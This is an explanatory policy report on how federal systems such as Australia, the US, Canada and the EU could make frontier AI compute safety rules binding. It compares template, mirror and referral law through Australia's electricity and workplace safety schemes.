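# How federal systems can make frontier compute safety rules binding across divided jurisdictions

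## What compute safety rules require and who holds the powers

Federations such as Australia, Canada and the United States divide the power to make law between a national government and the governments of states or provinces. The European Union's treaties divide powers in a comparable way between EU institutions and 27 member states. In all four places, one level of government mostly regulates the land where the largest AI computing sites stand, while another largely regulates the business of the companies those sites serve. Safety rules for the sites and companies therefore have to be binding in the areas each level controls. Governments can achieve this through national statutes, coordinated state laws, transfers of power from the states to the national parliament and, in Europe, EU regulations and directives.

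Frontier compute means the chips, data centres and power that companies use to train or run the most capable AI models. Training is the long calculation in which a model learns from data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. A compute safety rule regulates the equipment itself, or places an obligation on a company because of how much of the equipment it uses.

### Compute as a regulatory handle

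*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the usual case for regulating AI through compute. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues argue that this difference gives compute four properties useful for regulation. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Compute is also excludable, meaning that users can be denied access to chips, and it is quantifiable. Finally, a small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips, so governments have few companies to deal with.

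Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment at the largest site it tracks, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group, finds sites through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and sometimes infers their power from the cooling equipment it can see. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, though sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. A regulator can use this information to locate sites but not to learn what they are computing, since one data centre may run many jobs for many users.

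The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, work at 40% of full speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites two compute thresholds that this run would have exceeded: 10²⁶ operations in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act.

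Such a threshold would affect few companies. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) put the number of companies capable of a frontier training run at "only a few", each making one or two a year.

Compute is still a rough proxy for danger. Most risks rise gradually, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. The threshold also stays fixed, while the compute behind frontier training runs has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) reports four ways developers can stay under a threshold, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model,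 reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model already trained, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. The last matters because none of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* compares attaches any obligation to inference. Some dangerous systems, such as narrow models for military use, may also need little compute. These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, but it still has a practical advantage because regulators can find a gigawatt building much more easily than a file.

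### Site, operator and developer duties

Rules about frontier compute fall on three different things, and the differences largely decide which government can make them.

A site duty applies to a data centre as a place and may concern its location, water, physical security or power. For example, in July 2026 Australia's Prime Minister proposed that large data centres have a "legal obligation to underwrite their own new power supply", as quoted in MinterEllison's *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery*.

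An operator duty falls on the company that runs a data centre or rents out its computing. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, included duties of this kind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as reporting requirements for cloud providers that hosted clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations a second with networking above 100 gigabits a second. A cluster running perfectly at that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

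Developer duties fall on the company that trains the model and commonly include risk assessment, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act imposes duties of this kind on developers whose models pass its threshold.

One company may carry all three duties. Google owns chips and trains its own models on them, though it also sells computing to outside customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. In other cases, the duties would fall on different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. A site duty would attach to the building in Memphis, an operator duty to SpaceXAI and a developer duty to Anthropic. If a rule obliges "the company" to report a training run without specifying which company, each may assume that the other has done it.

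### What makes a rule binding

A rule is binding when someone can enforce it against an unwilling company. In a federation, that requires a legislature with valid power over the subject, a legal text in force where the company or site is located, a regulator with powers there, and a court that can hear the case.

A legislature must first have the constitutional power to make compute safety rules, because a statute passed without it is void. Hill (2021), in *Avoiding a 'Catch 22'*, explains that section 51 of the Australian Constitution lists most of the national parliament's powers and section 107 preserves those of the states. In the United States, Congress could probably regulate the design, siting and operation of data centres under its power over interstate commerce, according to Legis1, a website that summarised a September 2026 report by the Congressional Research Service, the research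 arm of Congress. No court has directly decided the point.

Governments in federations often announce common rules after a meeting of ministers, but the announcement is not itself law. Gastaldon (2011) explains in *National Scheme Legislation*, a research brief for the Queensland Parliament, that an intergovernmental agreement does not legally bind a state parliament to pass anything, although it may put the parliament under heavy practical pressure.

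Regulators and courts get less attention, but a rule can fail because of either even when everything else is in order. Suppose the US Congress used its commerce power to require large data centres to open their computing logs to inspectors, and a court upheld the statute. The statute would be in force in every state, and federal courts could hear cases under it. But if it relied on state inspectors, a state could refuse to provide them, because the anti-commandeering doctrine bars Congress from ordering state officials to act. To get the logs inspected there, Congress would have to pay for federal inspectors or offer the states money to take part.

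An invented federation of three states, Alder, Birch and Cedar, shows how enforcement can fail in court. Each state has validly enacted the same reporting rule for data centres and given a national inspectorate power to enforce it. The inspectorate discovers that an operator in Cedar concealed a training run and sues in the national court. However, the federation's constitution allows national courts to hear only cases that arise under national law. The rule is a law of Cedar, even though the other states have identical ones, so the judge has to dismiss the case. The operator pays no penalty unless Cedar's own courts will hear the inspectorate's case.

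### Who holds which power

The table shows which level of government holds the main powers over frontier compute. "National" means the Commonwealth government in Australia and the federal government in the United States and Canada. The Canadian column is based on the Constitution Act, 1867, and the European column is based on the EU treaties.

| Lever | Australia | United States | Canada | European Union |
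|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use | States, territories and councils | States and local governments | Provinces and municipalities | Member states |
| Electricity | States, mostly through a shared scheme | States for retail supply; national for wholesale | Provinces; national for exports | Shared; member states choose their energy sources |
| Water | States; national role in the Murray–Darling Basin | States for supply; national pollution standards | Provinces; national for fisheries and boundary waters | Shared; EU quality standards |
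| Companies | National, on powers from the states | States charter; national securities law | Both charter; provinces regulate securities | Member states, within EU directives |
| Trade and export | National for interstate and overseas trade | National for interstate and foreign trade | National for interprovincial and foreign trade | EU rules; member states license sensitive exports |
| National security | National | National | National | Member states |

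Site duties draw mainly on the powers in the first three rows, where states and provinces are strong. In the United States, the Federal Power Act leaves retail electricity sales, local distribution and most siting decisions to the states, as Womble's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections* explains. WilmerHale's *State Regulation of Data Centers* (2026) counted more than 200 state bills on data centres in 2025. In Australia, a developer may need approvals from state or territory planners, local councils and the national government. The national standards now in preparation would add to state planning systems rather than replace them, according to Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook*.

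Developer duties rely on the powers in the lower rows of the table, where national governments are generally stronger. Operator duties fall somewhere between, since a cloud provider both trades across borders and occupies a building with a grid connection. The EU is an exception to this pattern. In the US, Canada or Australia, a compute rule based on national security would be a matter for the national government, but in the EU it would fall to each member state. The EU therefore has to base its AI rules on other powers, chiefly those over the internal market.

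Powers are also divided less neatly in practice than in the table. States issue many American environmental permits under authority delegated by federal statute, and Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* notes that state requirements under those statutes may go beyond the federal ones. A national government that lacks direct power can also tax or spend. Congress could tax the electricity that data centres use, or attach conditions to grants for state regulators. Those conditions would have to be clear, relate to the purpose of the money and leave the states a real choice to refuse.

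### Template, mirror and referral law

When no single legislature has all the powers a rule needs, governments can combine theirs. Australia has done this more systematically than most federations. The *Protocol on Drafting National Uniform Legislation* (2018), maintained by the heads of Australia's legislative drafting offices through the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee, describes three main schemes. Alder, Birch and Cedar could use any of them to enact the same rule: the operator of any data centre above 100 megawatts must report every training run above a set size within seven days.

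Under a template law, also called an applied law, Alder's parliament enacts the full text. Birch and Cedar pass short Acts that apply Alder's text, including any later amendments, as their own law. Drafters use neutral terms such as "this jurisdiction" and "the court", which each state's short Act defines for that state. If the ministers later decide that three days is long enough, Alder amends its Act once and the deadline changes in all three states, without a vote in Birch or Cedar. Some parliaments dislike this arrangement. Western Australia, for example, generally refuses to adopt other states' laws with their future amendments, and instead passes consistent legislation of its own, which it then has to keep up to date.

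Under a mirror law, or model law, the ministers agree on a text and each parliament enacts its own copy. Alder might copy it faithfully, Birch might exempt sites already under construction, and Cedar might hold an election and pass its version two years late, after the ministers have changed the model. Shortening the deadline to three days would then take three more Acts. A 2006 paper by the national government's chief drafter, reprinted by the Parliamentary Counsel's Committee, lists the same causes of drift, including political disagreement, different existing laws and late introduction. The paper's worst case was the model law for the legal profession, which ministers had never finally settled, so each state's Act reflected the policy at the time that state introduced it.

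In a referral, Alder, Birch and Cedar each pass an Act that gives the national parliament the power to legislate on a subject ("reporting by data centres") or to enact a specific text. The national parliament then enacts a single law. Section 51(xxxvii) of the Australian Constitution provides for this, and also allows a state to adopt a national law that other states' referrals made possible. The referring states usually keep some control. They can reserve a right to end the referral, and they can insist on a say over amendments, either in the referral Acts or in a separate agreement between governments.

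Gastaldon reports how a Western Australian parliamentary committee weighed template law, mirror law and referral of powers. Template law offers the best prospect of lasting uniformity if it is supported by central administration and an agreement between governments, but the other parliaments give up scrutiny of the text. Mirror law protects state sovereignty best but is the most exposed to local amendment. Referral avoids a referendum, but it adds to the growth of national power, and the effect of a state's withdrawal is uncertain. The objection about scrutiny deserves some weight. Hill examined 173 reports by Western Australian committees and found that genuine encroachments on the state parliament were rare and came from particular practices. One of those practices was template law that another parliament can amend "from time to time", which is also what makes a template quick to update.

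Other classifications exist, including one with nine structures that Western Australia's committees used for years. In *Referred, applied and mirror legislation as primary structures of national uniform legislation* (2019), Guzyal Hill, a legal scholar then at Charles Darwin University, tested the competing lists against the drafters' inventory of 84 sets of uniform Acts. Referral, applied law and mirror law were the most common, and Hill proposed limiting the classification to those three.

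That result describes what governments have used and does not rank the options. *Categories of the 'Art of the Impossible'* (Hill, 2020) sorted the same 84 sets by how they became uniform or failed to. In 31, harmonisation built up slowly and could take decades. Only 16 were uniform from the outset, typically because of a political opening. Another 14 relied on pragmatic devices such as skeletal legislation, and in 23 the jurisdictions held firmly to their differences. A later statistical study of 69 major reforms, *Modelling sustainable uniformity of the Australian national uniform legislation through ordinal regression* (2023), found that uniformity does not depend mostly on the choice of structure. It advises governments to fund a national regulator and bring in most of Australia's nine jurisdictions (the Commonwealth, six states and two territories). This advice calls for some caution,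 because governments that already agree with one another are probably also readier to pay for a shared regulator. Even so, the finding suggests that choosing between template, mirror and referral is only part of the decision.

### Measuring speed, uniformity and enforcement gaps

Comparing schemes calls for measures that work equally well for an Australian template and a European directive.

Speed has four parts: the time from political agreement to a finished text, from that text to its first commencement anywhere, from commencement in the first jurisdiction to commencement in the last, and the time an amendment usually takes. A single overall figure would hide the differences between them. Cedar's two-year delay falls in the third interval, which would never have ended if Cedar had not acted. Amending quickly can also conflict with keeping laws uniform. According to the 2006 drafters' paper,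 when policy changes under a mirror law, governments must either live with different laws for a while or hold back the change until the last parliament has passed it. Delays are unusually damaging for compute rules because the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, if a rule took 21 months to move from agreement to commencement, the largest data centre at commencement would have eight times the capacity of the largest one at agreement.

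Uniformity is the degree to which the text, interpretation and enforcement of the rules are the same in every jurisdiction, both at the start and after amendments. An identical clause may operate differently across Australian jurisdictions because each has its own Interpretation Act, a statute on how to read other statutes. The problem is more serious for criminal offences. If an offence does not specify a mental element, the criminal codes of the Commonwealth and the two territories supply one by default, such as intention or recklessness, but the same words can have different consequences in the states. An operator that carelessly failed to report a run might therefore be guilty in one jurisdiction but not in another.

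An enforcement gap is conduct that a rule was meant to cover but that no regulator can lawfully or practically act against. Practical gaps are likely wherever regulators depend on what companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Legal gaps tend to arise when computing is split across borders. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar each require reports of runs above 10²⁶ operations, but count only the computing done on their own territory. A developer divides a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations equally among data centres in the three states. Each data centre operator records exactly 10²⁶ operations, so none has to report.

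## Template law: Australia's National Electricity Law and data centres

Australia's main electricity market runs on a template law, which applies to any large data centre that connects to the grid in the eastern and southern states. The scheme dates from the 1990s and was not designed for AI, but in 2026 governments began using it to regulate data centres, so it is a fair test of how a template law would work for compute rules. Data centres use about 3% of this grid's capacity and could use about 13% by 2036, according to a forecast reported by ACS, Australia's professional association for computing.

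### How the scheme works

The template, called the National Electricity Law, is a schedule to the National Electricity (South Australia) Act 1996. New South Wales, Victoria, Queensland, Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory each have an Act that applies the Law, including South Australia's later amendments, as their own law. The national parliament also has one, which covers offshore areas and other matters within its powers.

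The National Electricity Rules, a much longer and more technical text that sits under the Law, include the conditions for connecting to the grid. Energy ministers from all the governments meet in the Energy and Climate Change Ministerial Council, which sets policy and decides on changes to the Law. The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes the Rules. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the power system from day to day, and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) monitors compliance and can take companies to court. The AER is a national agency that enforces what is legally state law, and the constitutional limits on this kind of arrangement had already caused trouble in company law.

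Most of the Rules bind registered participants, such as generators and network companies. A data centre is usually a customer that buys power from a retailer, so the Rules affect it mainly when it negotiates a connection agreement with the local network company. That agreement sets the technical standards the site must meet before it can draw power. A regulator therefore has strong leverage over a new data centre but much less over one that is already connected.

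Western Australia and the Northern Territory are outside the market, and their grids are not connected to it. Western Australia has its own electricity laws. The Northern Territory has applied a modified version of the Law since 2016 and keeps its own version of the Rules. When the AEMC updated its connection standards in May 2025, it made a "differential rule" that left the Territory's version unchanged, pv magazine (2025) reported.

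### Changing the Law and changing the Rules

The ministerial council develops amendments to the Law, and South Australia's parliament then passes them. AEMC's *Data centre energy obligation* (2026), which gives advice to energy ministers, notes that the timing of passage depends on that parliament's schedule. Developing the amendment is usually the harder step, because governments have treated unanimous consent as necessary under the Australian Energy Market Agreement, the intergovernmental agreement behind the scheme. The national government therefore needed every participating state's support for its National Energy Guarantee in 2018, and it abandoned the plan without getting it.

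The need for unanimity is political rather than constitutional. South Australia's parliament could amend its own schedule without the other jurisdictions' agreement, and the change would apply automatically under their Acts. But those jurisdictions would then have good reason to repeal their Acts, which would break up the scheme.

A rule change does not need any government's consent, and ministers have no vote or veto on it. Anyone can ask the AEMC for one, including a minister or a private company. The AEMC consults on the request, publishes a draft decision, consults again and then decides. It may also make a different rule from the one requested if it prefers. It assesses rules against the National Electricity Objective, which requires them to serve electricity consumers over the long run. The objective covers the price, quality, safety, reliability and security of supply, and cuts in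 emissions.

Press coverage in July 2026 did not clearly distinguish amendments to the Law from changes to the Rules. *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules* (Stan, 2026) reported that the national plan for data centres required unanimity, so any state could veto it. Two days later, *Australian data centre green push on despite opposition* (Argus, 2026) reported that ministers had agreed to develop rule changes over the objections of two jurisdictions. Both reports make sense if a single state can block an amendment to the Law but not a change to the Rules.

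### Technical standards for large loads

The first attempt to write data centres into the Rules began with an AEMO review of the standards for connecting to the grid. The review, finished in December 2023, concluded that growth in data centres and similar loads could put the power system at risk, because data centres protect their equipment by disconnecting from the grid when the voltage dips. In July 2024, 60 data centres in Virginia disconnected at the same time during a single fault, according to the AEMC, and the grid suddenly lost 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand.

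AEMO asked for new standards in April 2024. The AEMC opened consultation in May 2025, combining AEMO's request with two related ones from Rod Hughes Consulting, a private firm. In March 2026 it published a draft rule that would require large data centres to stay connected through ordinary faults. PV Tech's *Australia’s AEMC proposes new standards to prevent data centre blackouts* describes three tiers of facility: up to 30 MW, from 30 to 100 MW, and 100 MW or more.

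The AEMC responded to technical objections to the draft by reconvening a working group of industry experts, which met in July 2026 to refine the tiers and voltage requirements. AEMC's *Notice under National Electricity Law* (2026) extended the deadline for a final decision to 29 October 2026.

### The energy ministers' decisions in 2026

On 8 May 2026, ministers went beyond technical standards and agreed that data centres should invest in enough new renewable generation and "firming" to offset all the electricity they use. Firming means supply or storage that is available when wind and solar are not, such as batteries or gas turbines. Every jurisdiction except Queensland supported the agreement, according to W.Media's *Australian ministers back push for new rules* (2026). The council then asked the AEMC how to make the policy binding.

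The AEMC recommended four measures, and its advice shows how much depends on whether a duty belongs in the Law or the Rules:

- New data centres would buy certificates from new renewable generators to match their consumption. The AEMC thought national legislation was the best place for this duty.
- Data centres would have to prove to the AER that they had enough firm contracts to cover their load. A rule change could do this, but the AEMC would ideally amend the Law as well.
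- Data centres above a certain size would have to register with AEMO. This needs only a rule change, and would make it possible to impose other duties on them through the Rules.
- Data centres that agreed to reduce demand when the network was under strain, or that located beside generation or storage, would get a faster connection process. This also needs only a rule change.

On 28 July 2026, the council agreed to develop rule changes along these lines and consider them in September. Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed this, and Queensland dissented from the whole communique, as W.Media's *Australian AI data centre framework faces state split over renewable requirements* (2026) reported. The agreement let a jurisdiction opt out of the requirement to build new renewable generation locally, for example if it was too small to host any.

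The rule changes went ahead despite the dissent, but it affected their content. Mallesons' *Three major data centre reforms announced on 5 August 2026* (2026) expected Queensland's position to obstruct any amendment to the Law, making a combination of national legislation and rule changes the likelier route. The AEMC had warned ministers that without an amendment to the Law, the AER could rely only on the existing civil penalties for breaching the Rules and on cutting off power, which "may not be adequate". A penalty that deters an ordinary electricity customer may be a minor business expense for a company running a multibillion-dollar AI site. By blocking an amendment to the Law, a state that cannot veto a rule can still keep the penalties for breaching it low.

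The national energy minister, Chris Bowen, lodged two rule change requests of his own without waiting for the council, using the same process as Rod Hughes Consulting. Mallesons reported that he identified seven gaps in the Rules for the AEMC to close, most of them about who pays for the grid. For example, data centres on local networks would pay for the upgrades they make necessary on the high-voltage network, and would probably have to provide bank guarantees in case they never used the capacity built for them. The AEMC received one of the requests on 22 July and had not formally started work on it by early August.

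In October, Bowen proposed a rule change that could force data centres to power down to help keep the grid stable (Hannam, 2026, *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*). The proposal resembles the AEMC's July advice, under which data centres that failed to secure enough firm contracts would be among the first to lose power in a shortage.

### New South Wales as a test of uniformity

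On 5 August 2026, while the national process was still under way, New South Wales introduced its own bill on grid access. The Electricity Infrastructure Investment Amendment Bill 2026 would let the state's energy minister authorise or prohibit access to specified parts of the network by "large load infrastructure", and would make those users pay for the network upgrades they need. The bill sets a minimum connection size of 5 MW, which regulations could raise.

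An accompanying consultation paper proposed a threshold of 15 MW. According to Corrs' *NSW data centre guidelines and network connection consultation paper*, a data centre above that size would post a bond of A$30,000 per MW when it applied to connect. It would also pay an upgrade fee of A$200,000 per MW in the Sydney, Newcastle and Wollongong area, or A$100,000 elsewhere in the state. Its connection agreement would require it to cut its grid demand by 25% for up to two hours when the grid was under stress.

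A 20 MW data centre would come under the same Law in Sydney and Brisbane, and the AEMC's draft standards would place it in the lowest tier in both cities. But New South Wales would also require it to post a A$600,000 bond, pay a A$4 million fee and give up 5 MW on request. Queensland would impose none of these duties.

New South Wales can do this because the National Electricity Law applies there only as a law of New South Wales, so another Act of the same parliament can add to it or override it. The template's text is uniform across states, but a state can still regulate the same companies in other ways. Victoria did so in September with a framework that requires data centres to secure their own renewable supply, according to Enerdata's *Victoria state (Australia) tightens rules for data centre development* (2026).

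These differences may not last, since the New South Wales paper says the state may retire its requirements once national reforms make them unnecessary. Until then, companies may face the new duties before any parliament or the AEMC has finished making them. According to Clayton Utz, the state's transmission company already refuses to connect data centres that do not meet several of the proposed obligations. A connection policy can take effect quickly, but it is a weaker basis for a safety duty than a statute, because the company can change it and a regulator may have no power to enforce it.

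### Do template laws bypass parliaments?

The usual objection to template laws is that they hand one parliament's job to another. The electricity scheme goes further, because the AEMC, which is not a parliament, writes most of the detail. A Queensland voter who dislikes a new connection rule has no Queensland MP to hold accountable for voting for it.

One reply is that parliaments can keep a right to disallow changes. The Parliamentary Counsel's Committee describes a hybrid scheme in which each parliament enacts its own copy of a model law and allows its government to adopt nationally agreed amendments, which the parliament can reject. That would answer much of the objection, but under the electricity scheme no parliament can disallow the AEMC's rules. Governments designing a template for compute could include such a power, though it would add some delay and a risk that the texts would diverge.

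Any participating parliament could leave the scheme by repealing or amending the Act that applies the Law, and none has given up that power permanently. Leaving would be very difficult, though, because a state would have to write replacement rules for a grid it physically shares with its neighbours. States tend to opt out of particular rules instead. *Deeply disappointing* (Williamson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 South Australia blocked a rule under the parallel national gas scheme that would have made customers pay up front for new gas connections.

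A template for compute rules would lack the shared grid that holds the electricity scheme together. If Queensland withdrew from a common rule on reporting training runs, its data centres would keep working and might attract business from other states. A parliament could therefore leave more easily, which weakens the democratic objection but also makes uniformity harder to maintain.

### How fast the scheme moves

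Governments agreed on the legislation for the original scheme in 1996, and South Australia enacted it the same year. The law first took effect when the market began trading in December 1998, more than two years later, and much of that time was spent building the market itself. Some jurisdictions took much longer to join. Tasmania joined in 2005, the Northern Territory adopted a modified version in 2016, and Western Australia has never joined.

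Amendments, by contrast, can take effect in all the participating jurisdictions on the same day once South Australia's parliament or the AEMC has changed the text. The delay comes before that and, for the Law, depends largely on how quickly ministers agree. The Energy and Climate Change Ministerial Council met only three times in 2025. Once ministers agree, a change can move quickly. In December 2018 they approved the Retailer Reliability Obligation, which requires electricity retailers to hold firm contracts when a shortage is likely, and it began in July 2019.

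Mallesons estimates that a standard change to the Rules takes 6 to 12 months, while the AEMC allowed 12 to 18 months for the data centre package. The technical standards for large loads took longer than either. AEMO's request waited 13 months before consultation began, the draft came 10 months later, and the October deadline for a final decision fell about 30 months after the request. AEMO's fast-tracked companion request took 13 months. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre would rise nearly twentyfold in 30 months.

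The duty to offset demand will also take years to take effect. Ministers agreed on it in May 2026, but the AEMC expected the contract, registration and connection measures to take 24 to 36 months from the submission of the rule change requests. Half of that time is for AEMO and the AER to write guidelines and set up their systems. If the requests had been submitted in September 2026, the duties would have started between September 2028 and September 2029.

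A single state can act much faster. New South Wales introduced an earlier amendment to the same electricity infrastructure Act on 5 August 2025, and it received royal assent eight days later. The 2026 bill would still need regulations and an access scheme before it affected anyone, and Mallesons thought both could be in place within 12 months.

### What a connection rule could and could not do

Some site duties would fit easily into the Rules, most clearly a duty to reduce load. Korte, an AEMC commissioner, has pointed out that the equipment that lets data centres drop off the grid suddenly also lets them reduce demand quickly on request. AI training suits this better than most computing because a company can often reschedule it.

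Metering and some kinds of disclosure would also fit. The AEMC's registration proposal could require data centres to send AEMO live data on their power use, and AEMO's *Electricity Rule Change Request* (2026) seeks better visibility of large loads. One of Bowen's requests would make network companies publish the developer, location, capacity and timing of existing and planned data centre connections, which would give a compute regulator a list of sites.

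But the disclosure requirement would not cover a data centre's customers, who may be the companies training the models. Power data cannot supply the missing information. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each using about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 140 MW. A meter would show that load clearly, and a distinctive pattern might suggest a long training run. It could not reliably show what the model was, who was training it or whether the chips were answering users' questions instead.

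A data centre's operator may not know what computing takes place inside it. The AEMC distinguishes large cloud companies, which control both the building and the computing in it, from co-location providers, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. Co-location providers account for a significant share of Australia's existing data centres. The AEMC recommended making the data centre's owner legally responsible for the proposed energy duties. This is sensible for electricity, but if a duty to report training runs were assigned the same way, it would fall on co-location providers that cannot see their customers' training runs.

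The AEMC could not reasonably make a rule imposing duties about a model itself, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities or reporting incidents. The "safety" in the National Electricity Objective concerns the supply of electricity, and evaluating a model does not make that supply safer. For the same reason, AEMO probably could not stop a dangerous training run by using its power to direct a registered data centre, unless the run also threatened the grid. Ministers could amend the Law to widen its purpose, but they would have to agree unanimously, which they failed to do in July on a much more modest change.

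Even the duties that do fit would miss some sites. The AEMC designed its package for data centres that connect to the grid, so a site with its own power station and no grid connection would avoid it. Beetaloo Energy has proposed a 2-gigawatt AI data centre precinct in the Northern Territory that would run on local gas. It would be in a jurisdiction outside the market and would not use power from the market's grid. A company could also split its computing among several sites below the size threshold, and the AEMC has not yet decided how its rules should treat companies with several data centres.

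## Mirror law: Australia's model work health and safety Acts

Australia has regulated workplace safety through mirror law since 2012, long enough to see how the copied Acts have fared. No parliament leads the scheme as South Australia's does for electricity, so a change to the model law takes effect in a state only if that state's parliament passes it. The laws also apply to data centres, because they are workplaces for the people who build and run them.

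### One agreement, eight Acts

In the 1980s a national commission wrote safety standards that had no legal force unless a jurisdiction put them into its own regulations. Safe Work Australia, the body that now maintains the model laws, reports that governments differed significantly in which standards they adopted and how they worded them.

Workplace ministers decided in February 2008 that model legislation would work better. In July the Commonwealth, states and territories signed an intergovernmental agreement to produce a model Act, model regulations, codes of practice and a common enforcement policy. Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2025) explains that the governments also promised to keep their laws consistent and not to amend them without the endorsement of workplace safety ministers. These promises were not legally binding.

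A panel of three experts made 232 recommendations, and a public draft of the Act attracted 480 submissions. Ministers endorsed the revised Act in December 2009, and Safe Work Australia settled the final wording in April 2010. The model regulations followed in November 2011, less than two months before the agreed starting date of 1 January 2012. Five of the nine jurisdictions still started on time.

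| Jurisdiction | Model law took effect | Delay after the agreed date |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth | 1 January 2012 | None |
| New South Wales | 1 January 2012 | None |
| Queensland | 1 January 2012 | None |
| Australian Capital Territory | 1 January 2012 | None |
| Northern Territory | 1 January 2012 | None |
| South Australia | 1 January 2013 | 1 year |
| Tasmania | 1 January 2013 | 1 year |
| Western Australia | 31 March 2022 | 10 years, 3 months |
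| Victoria | Never | Still outside |

Western Australia objected to the level of penalties, union officials' right to enter workplaces and a reversed burden of proof in discrimination cases, according to the company Global Vision Media (2017). In November 2020 its parliament passed a version of the model that left out the part on union entry and relied on the state's existing industrial relations statute instead.

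Victoria announced in 2012 that it would not adopt the model in its current form, citing the cost to business, and kept its own Act of 2004. Safe Work Australia's *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026) summarises consultations in which business groups were still asking Victoria to join. Staying out has sometimes let Victoria move faster. In 2021 it made special rules for silica dust, which causes an incurable lung disease, while the national model's silica rules were not strengthened until September 2024.

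The scheme took 17 months to go from the intergovernmental agreement to an endorsed text, and about two more years to reach its first commencement. Western Australia joined ten years and three months after that. Late adoption also happens outside mirror law, as some jurisdictions were slow to join the electricity scheme and EU member states often enact directives late.

### How the copies came to differ

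Some differences were planned. "Jurisdictional notes" in the model Act mark where a parliament may adapt the text to its own courts or criminal law. Many others appeared later. The table lists some that are easy to measure, including fines for a Category 1 offence, the most serious breach of a safety duty short of industrial manslaughter.

| Rule | Model | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum company fine for industrial manslaughter | A$18 million | New South Wales: A$20 million. Only the Commonwealth and South Australia match the model. |
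| Maximum company fine for a Category 1 offence, July 2025 | A$11.8 million | Commonwealth: A$17 million |
| Possible fall that makes construction work "high risk" | More than 2 metres | South Australia: more than 3 metres, until July 2026 |
| Size at which building work becomes a "construction project" | A$250,000 | South Australia: A$450,000. Northern Territory: A$500,000. Western Australia: five or more people working at once. |

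The offence of industrial manslaughter makes employers criminally liable for causing a death at work. Several jurisdictions created it on their own, and pressure for tougher laws grew after four people died on a ride at Dreamworld, a Queensland theme park, in 2016. In 2023 ministers added a jurisdictional note to the model law that let each parliament keep or write its own version. All nine jurisdictions now have the offence, but they differ on its elements, the people it covers and who decides whether to prosecute. In Western Australia the Director of Public Prosecutions decides, while Queensland has a separate prosecutor for workplace safety. In *The problems with Australia's industrial manslaughter laws*, Neilson (2026) described a patchwork that lawyers find hard to navigate with confidence.

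Penalties diverged even where ministers had agreed on a change. Amendments to the model Act in July 2023 raised fines, sorted them into tiers and provided for indexation. By September 2025 only the Commonwealth and the Australian Capital Territory had adopted all of these changes. New South Wales had raised its fines but left out the tiers.

Copies can also move back towards the model. Climate Control News' *SA amends safety framework* (2026) reported that South Australia lowered its fall threshold, which determines which construction jobs need a written safety plan, from three metres to two on 1 July 2026. Between 2020 and 2022, 149 of the state's construction workers fell from above two metres, though some of them presumably fell more than three metres and so were already covered by the old rule. A compute rule would also depend on a threshold. If one state required reports of training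 runs above 10²⁶ operations and its neighbour set the line at 3 × 10²⁶, a developer could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁶ in the second state without reporting it.

On at least one point, most of the jurisdictions that adopted the model law now depart from it. The model regulations exempt psychological risks at work from the "hierarchy of controls", which requires employers to eliminate a hazard if they can before turning to weaker measures such as training. Western Australia and Tasmania follow the model, but the Commonwealth, Queensland, South Australia and both territories apply the hierarchy to these risks. An employer that complied only with the model regulations could therefore break the law in those five jurisdictions.

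### New South Wales and digital work systems

The most recent departure is a New South Wales Act on "digital work systems", passed in February 2026. The Act defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. Employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that these systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk. A separate duty in section 21A covers systems that allocate work. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* lists the risks employers will have to assess, including excessive workloads, surveillance and discriminatory decisions.

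The Act also lets union officials with entry permits require help to access and inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. Only the provisions about guidelines for this power took effect immediately. The duties were to start by proclamation after the state regulator had consulted on and published the guidelines, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*.

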